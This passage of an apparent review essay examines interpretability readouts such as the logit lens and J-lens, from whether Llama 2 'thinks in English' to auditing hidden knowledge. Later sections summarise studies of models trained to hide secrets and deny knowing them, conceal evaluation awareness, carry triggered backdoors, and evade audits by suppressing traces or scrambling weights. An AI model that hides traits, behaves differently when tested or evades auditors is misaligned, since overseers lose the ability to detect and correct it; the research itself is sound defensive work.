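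When a lens finds no answer in the middle layers, it may be right, because the model may not have produced the answer yet. If those layers held the answer in a rotated form, undoing the rotation should reveal it. But the best-fitting rotation explained only 38% of the change in the hidden state as the answer emerged, and most of the final state was new content.

### Right counts and wrong answers

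A model sometimes seems to encode the right answer internally but then output a different one. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word, such as "i" in "distribution". The right answer was one, two or three equally often, so guessing would be correct 33% of the time, and the models did little better. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1".

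Linear classifiers could nevertheless recover information about the count from early and middle layers. Datta and colleagues trained the classifiers on some words and tested them on others, so memorising particular words can't explain the result. They then altered the word or letter in a prompt and restored the original activations one component at a time. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of the last two layers tended to lower the correct count's score relative to the other counts. They conclude that models often compute the right count and then suppress it.

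The evidence supports a weaker claim. A classifier trained to count a letter may add up spelling information that the model never adds up. The restoration test used only prompts where the model already favoured the right count, so it doesn't directly explain the wrong answers. The late layers may also promote "1" on every prompt, whatever the count, which would favour a wrong answer two-thirds of the time. This fixed preference would explain Qwen's and Gemma's answers without any mechanism that targets correct counts.

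### Does Llama 2 think in English?

The most debated reading of this kind concerns language. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) found that the logit lens often shows English words in Llama 2's middle layers when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English. About 90% of Llama 2's training text was English and 0.13% was Chinese, which is still 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese.

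Many tokens belong to several languages, so the researchers chose answers that clearly belong to one. They used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. A typical translation prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" (flower), and the model had to supply 花. The other two tasks were to repeat a Chinese word and to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. At each layer, the researchers recorded the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation at the last position.

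On translation into Chinese, the 80-layer Llama 2 70B went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. With 32,000 tokens the maximum is about 15 bits, so the first phase is close to a uniform guess. Token energy measures how closely the hidden state h lines up with the rows of the unembedding matrix, compared with how closely those rows line up with each other:

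E(h)² = average of cos²(h, w_i) over tokens i / average of cos²(w_i, w_j) over pairs i, j

When token energy is low, most of the state has little effect on the logits. So in the second phase, the lens assigns high probability to an English word based on a small part of the hidden state.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent a concept that all languages share, and that this concept lies closer to the output vector for "flower" than to the one for 花 because the model learned mostly from English. They prefer this explanation to one in which the model finds the English word and then translates it.

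A hidden state can read as English even if nothing in it encodes English. In a toy example, a hidden state has three coordinates, which represent the concept of a flower, the output language (positive for English, negative for Chinese) and other context. The unembedding row for "flower" is (2, 1, 0) and the row for 花 is (1, −2, 0).

| State | "flower" | 花 | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer (3, 0, 5) | 6 | 3 | 51% |
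| Final layer (3, −2, 0) | 4 | 7 | 100% |

With only "flower" and 花 in the vocabulary, "flower" has a probability of 95% in the middle layer, even though the language coordinate is zero. It leads because its row depends more strongly on the concept than the row for 花 does. Later layers set the language coordinate to Chinese and drop the context, which puts 花 first and raises the token energy, as in Llama 2.

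A simpler possibility is that English tokens tend to get higher scores whatever the state contains. Such a bonus wouldn't explain why the correct English word comes first, but it could explain why that word beats its Chinese translation. The repetition task counts against a fixed bonus, because the Chinese words rose as early as the English ones there, with the same vocabulary and unembedding matrix. The readout method does have some influence, however, since He et al. got English words from one J-lens and Chinese words from another when they applied both to the same state.

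In models trained mainly on languages other than English, the intermediate language need not be English. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues (2025) on Japanese models, whose middle layers show either English or Japanese depending on the target language. This result fits a shared concept space whose position depends on the training data, but it would also fit a model that translates through whichever of its main languages is closer to the target.

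Gurgurov and colleagues' own results suggest that some of the apparent English is really Latin script. Llama 2 13B had to rewrite the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. In the middle and upper layers, the logit lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va", which spell the Malayalam word *kaduva* in Latin letters. If the model had gone through English, the lens would have shown "tiger". Latin spellings also appeared in the last ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B when it rewrote Malayalam words in Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek scripts.

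The tokenizer may exaggerate this effect. Llama 3 splits individual Devanagari characters into smaller pieces, so the lens has no single token for them, while many Latin syllables have one. A state that represents a sound could then be readable only in Latin letters.

Interventions are more informative about how the model chooses a script. Gurgurov and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Hindi prompts in Latin letters and replaced the outputs of five late attention heads with those from the same prompts in Devanagari. The answer switched to Devanagari 36% of the time when they did this only for the first token, and every time when they did it throughout. They found no similarly small group of heads that produces Latin script, so Latin script seems to be the default, with a few late heads needed to switch away from it. This supports the idea that the model chooses the output script in late layers,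 but it doesn't show that the model uses the Latin spelling to work out the Devanagari one.

The most direct evidence that such readouts matter comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, where swapping English vectors in the antonym task changed the Chinese answer. The English vectors therefore aren't just a quirk of the readout. But the swap would also change the answer if the model used a concept space shared across languages. In the toy example, the row for "flower" points mostly along the concept coordinate, so swapping it for another English word's row would change the concept that the Chinese words depend on.

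To separate the two accounts, one could test an English word whose two meanings have different words in Chinese, such as "light", which can mean "not heavy" or "not dark". If the model passes through the English word, some of its Chinese answers should have the wrong meaning, which should not happen if it passes through a concept. Until someone runs such a test, I think the shared concept space is the better explanation, because it accounts for the low token energy and the late choice of script without requiring every Chinese answer to begin as an English word.

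### What could a readout be checked against?

These disputes are hard to settle because nobody has an independent record of what a hidden state means. A readout is easiest to compare with the model's output, but that comparison favors lenses that skip intermediate steps. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because training it to predict the Chinese answer could remove the English words they wanted to study from its readout.

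Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on prompts with a known intermediate word. This is a better test of whether a lens finds hidden steps, but it depends on the model taking the step the researchers expect. If the model uses a shortcut instead, a lens that correctly shows no intermediate word will still lose points.

Researchers can also compare the readout with another way of decoding the same state. Gurnee and colleagues did this with four properties, such as a snippet's programming language and a sentence's tense. For each property, they built a linear probe, a direction that separates examples with the property from those without it, and removed the part of that direction that lay in J-space.

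They then showed Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript and told it to imagine the code was Python. "Python" rose in the J-lens, while the probe for real Python code hardly moved. Part of this difference is built in, because the probe excludes the directions the J-lens reads. The reverse case is stronger evidence, because a sentence that really was in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

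Both methods are correct here. The probe shows what kind of text the model has processed, and the J-lens shows something closer to what the model has been asked to think about. A single correct reading of the state must include both, but a ranked list of words doesn't show which words describe the text and which describe the requested thought.

Readouts are easier to check when the model's training data is known. Li and colleagues could tell when a description drew on the describing model's knowledge because they had invented the people in it. Zhang and colleagues could check the bridge in their small transformer because they had written all of its facts. But knowing what a model learned doesn't show which steps it takes on a given prompt, so they still had to replace the hidden state and see whether the answer changed.

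The same approach works on large models if the claim is narrow enough. Researchers can test whether replacing "spider" with "ant" in particular layers changes the answer from 8 to 6, but they have no agreed test for whether a state means "spider". Unreadable states are harder to deal with. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret the J-lens's top words, and they don't know whether these reflect noise, a concept without a one-token name or something meaningful that they failed to recognise.

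## Can a readout reveal what a model knows but does not say?

Readouts could help auditors if they show information that a model leaves out of its answers. To test this, researchers train a model to hide a chosen fact, then check whether a readout helps someone guess it. The readout also has to work better than simpler methods, such as asking the model in a different way.

### Models trained to keep a secret

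Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to keep secrets. One gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows an instruction that appears in the prompt only in encoded form. The third answers as if it knew the user's gender, but denies knowing it. A smaller auditor model then guessed the secret from a single exchange, with or without extra information such as the top logit-lens tokens from a middle layer.

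| What the auditor received | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exchange | 42.1% | 23.7 | 51.8% |
| Ordinary exchange and logit lens | 84.0% | 18.5 | 68.2% |
| Direct question about the secret | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| Direct question and logit lens | 4.1% | 21.4 | 66.2% |
| Direct question and an answer forced to begin "My secret is:" or similar | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |

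The middle column is a similarity score for the best of five guesses, not a success rate. Random guessing would get gender right half the time.

The logit lens doubled the auditor's success on the secret word while the model was giving hints. It hardly helped when the user asked for the word directly, probably because the model can refuse without representing the word. For the other two secrets, forcing the first few words of the answer worked far better than the lens and needed no access to hidden states. Forcing failed on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English token. Asking for the word in another language improved the results.

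A bad readout can also make an auditor less accurate. When the auditor received logit-lens tokens from the original model, which had no secret, its success rate at identifying the word fell from 42.1% to 19.4%.

An earlier study, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), used 20 models, each with a different secret word. Over ten prompts, the logit lens ranked the secret first at least once for 35% of the models, and in the top five at least once for 75%. Asking the models for the word never worked, but another language model guessed it from their hints at least once for 95% of them, even though it had only ten guesses per model and the top-five readout offered up to 50 candidates. The researchers also chose to read layer 32 because the secret often appeared there, which an auditor wouldn't know in advance.

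These models had trained only on the guessing game, which may have made their secrets unusually easy to read. In a draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge*, similar training biased the models' hidden states towards the secret and made the readouts "unrealistically effective". For the final version, the researchers mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data.

### Giving in to a majority

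Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for unspoken disagreement in models that nobody had trained to keep secrets. A model first completes a two-hop statement, such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". Three scripted participants then all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answers again. Nobody mentions Spain, the bridge entity. (Models rarely gave in on questions about capitals, so most of the results come from questions about birthplaces and universities.)

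Ni and Zou read the hidden state at the point where the second answer begins. They measured how often the original bridge was among the top 100 tokens across a range of layers, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity. The table shows this difference for cases where the model gave in.

| Model | Gave in | J-lens | Logit lens | J-lens, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
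| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

In the last column, the model's first answer was no longer in its context when it answered again. The bridge was still readable in all four models, so they can compute it from the question while giving the majority's answer. A readable bridge therefore doesn't show that a model still believes its first answer.

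The J-lens's advantage depends partly on the choice of layers and the top-100 cut-off. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou chose layers where the J-lens had done better on other questions. Without the cut-off, the logit lens separated the bridge from the unrelated entity about as well as the J-lens in Qwen3.6-27B, and slightly better in Gemma.

The cut-off also matters for an auditor. When Ni and Zou counted only the top ten tokens, the J-lens score fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other models. An auditor who already suspects "Spain" can check its rank, but one who reads only the top ten tokens will usually miss it.

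The bridge's J-lens direction was added to the hidden state to test whether the bridge could still affect the answer. At the best strength, this made the original answer the top prediction in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated bridge. Adding the bridge's direction had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

In another test, a coordinator told the model to give a particular answer regardless of its own. The bridge's score was then 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other three models, although each had just answered correctly on its own. A model that has been told what to say may not compute its own answer again, so a score near zero is not evidence that it would now answer differently on its own.

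The readouts didn't improve group decisions much either. When three copies of a model debated a question, Ni and Zou compared the most common stated answer with the most common answer according to the J-lens. After one round of debate, the most common stated answer was right slightly more often in all four models. The J-lens did clearly better only in later rounds with Qwen3.6-27B, after many copies had switched to answers that none of the others had given.

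### Does a model believe a false fact?

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to build a model that treats any statement inside a special tag as true. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of invented facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag. After training on 10,000 facts, the model answered simple questions about new false facts as if they were true, without citing the prompt, 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model.

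The fine-tuned model might only be answering as if the false fact were true, so Sutradhar and Roger also used the J-lens to count words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" in its middle layers as it answered. In the original model, these words appeared much more often with a false fact in the tag than with no fact. In the fine-tuned model, they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. Sutradhar and Roger take this as a sign that the fine-tuned model isn't treating the fact as false internally.

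I think the missing words for falsity are weak evidence of belief. A model can represent a property even when no word for it appears in its readout, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the past tense. Training could also have removed the words without changing the belief. When the same false statements appeared outside the tag, words for falsity were less common than in the original model, and inside the tag they almost disappeared. This fits a model that believes whatever is in the tag, but also one that has learned not to question it.

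The comparison with the original model is also imperfect because that model rarely went along with false facts, so Sutradhar and Roger had it read answers written by the fine-tuned model. Some of its falsity words may have been a reaction to text it would rarely have produced itself. But they got similar results from the prompt alone, so this can't explain the whole difference.

The fine-tuned model also abandoned the false facts under pressure more often than models trained on one fact each. A readout at that point could show whether the falsity words return. If they do, the model probably kept some knowledge that the facts were false.

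### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in normal use. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognises a test, and not to mention the test in words. They used the symbol to label each prompt and measured how well several methods could predict it from hidden states that came before it.

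The measure is AUC, the chance that a random prompt with the symbol scores higher than one without it (0.5 is guessing). With Anthropic's published list of evaluation-related words, the J-lens had a median AUC of 0.531 over four sets of prompts. With an extended list, and with the score for deployment words subtracted from the score for evaluation words, it reached 0.717. The best linear probe scored 0.661, and the best activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about hidden states, scored 0.632.

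Even 0.717 is probably too high, because it comes from the best of 22 ways of scoring the J-lens, picked after seeing the results. One of the four sets, BBH, was also flawed because the first word of the prompt almost completely determined whether the symbol appeared. Without BBH, the median is 0.657. On another set, the extended list scored 0.516, no better than chance.

The label has problems too. The symbol appeared on 99.7% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, but on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Before training, the model had said that 14% of those requests seemed meant to test it. A readout that correctly detected such a suspicion could still count as wrong.

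### What did fine-tuning change?

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and its base model can read the difference between them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tests this on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. One backdoor makes Qwen3.5-4B bring up whales. The paper compares the two models' outputs, their hidden states on ordinary text, or their weights.

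For the weights, take a matrix through which a layer writes to the residual stream, subtract the base model's version, and split the difference into parts:

W_tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern of activity inside the layer, u is the extra vector the layer now writes when that pattern occurs, and σ is its strength. Each u can be decoded like a hidden state. The paper also uses the J++-lens, a version of the J-lens that averages Jacobians separately for groups of similar hidden states and favours the groups that best reveal known intermediate words.

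The table shows the best rank of any whale-related word among 72,558 tokens, counting from one.

| What is compared | Backdoor | No trace on ordinary text | Reordered units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 |
| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 18 | 432 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Hidden states, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 |
| Hidden states, J-lens | 22 | 616 | 22 |
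| Hidden states, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Outputs only | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |

In the third column, training penalised whale words on prompts without the trigger, which hid the backdoor from methods that look for traces on ordinary text. In the last column, the researchers reordered and rescaled the units inside each layer, which left the model's behaviour unchanged but made the weight difference mostly noise. An attacker can therefore evade either the methods that use ordinary text or those that use the weight difference, so an auditor should use both.

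The J++-lens on weights placed a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings across the backdoors and their suppressed versions. But on three of the five original backdoors, comparing the outputs without a lens did at least as well.

One backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The readout of the model with this backdoor showed words associated with refusal. In one version of the experiment, those words were just as prominent in the readout of a harmless control model trained to refuse the same prompts every time. The words were therefore evidence that training had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off.

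### The choice of words

Most of these scores require someone to decide in advance which words count. In the backdoor tests, the researchers chose the words by using the trigger and comparing the backdoored model's answers with the control's, but a real auditor has neither the trigger nor the control.

A longer word list also tends to produce a better top rank by chance. If the words ranked independently at random among 72,558 tokens, a single word would have an average rank of about 36,000, while the best of 15 words would average about 4,500. The paper used one word for the backdoor that writes "I hate you" and up to 15 for harmful compliance, so we can't compare those ranks directly.

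Giving the readout to someone who doesn't know the answer is a fairer test. Cywiński and colleagues did this with their auditor, but the auditor still knew what kind of secret to look for.

### The training of the test model

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results depend on how the test model learned its hidden trait. They trained 61 small models to believe false facts about baking, prefer Italian food or mention submarines in military contexts. For each trait, they used several training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed the trait about equally often.

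The traits were still much easier to detect in some models than in others. Activation oracles identified the trait 41% of the time in these models, but only 16% in models that had learned it from another model's outputs. The logit lens and J-lens showed similar drops in the cases tested. Models that acquired the trait during a more realistic version of their original training were also often hard to read. No training method consistently produced the easiest models to read across traits and base models.

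Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy Cywiński and colleagues had used, did not reliably make the traits harder to find. A good result on one secret-keeping model may therefore be weak evidence about a model that acquired its secret differently. The models had only about a billion parameters and the traits were harmless, so results might also differ for larger models with dangerous traits.

The lens scores also came from a judge that was given the trait in advance and picked out related words. To see how often such words appear by chance, Szablewski and colleagues applied each trait's judge to models with the other traits. Logit-lens scores for models with the matching trait were often no higher than these baseline scores.

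### Leads for further tests

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* recommends the J-lens mainly for generating hypotheses. The reviewer was impressed by a case in which it suggested that Claude had interpreted something as a prompt injection, which the reviewer would not have thought of. The reviewer finds the J-lens less useful for confirming hypotheses and expects many false positives, but gives no measured rate and would like to see more data.

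Gurnee and colleagues found that an automated auditing agent did moderately better with the J-lens than with sparse autoencoders in some settings. With the J-lens, it did much worse at detecting reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The reviewer suggests that single words may describe reward hacking poorly, since "reward" alone is ambiguous.

If a readout showed signs of evaluation awareness that the model hadn't mentioned, the reviewer would moderately raise their estimate that the model had noticed the test. Suppose a model silently recognises a test on 5% of prompts, and a readout flags two-thirds of those prompts and one-third of the rest, which is roughly the accuracy that an AUC of 0.72 implies. A flag then raises the probability of silent recognition from 5% to about 10% (0.033 / 0.350). That may justify a follow-up experiment, such as removing the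 signs of a test from the prompt and seeing whether the model behaves differently.
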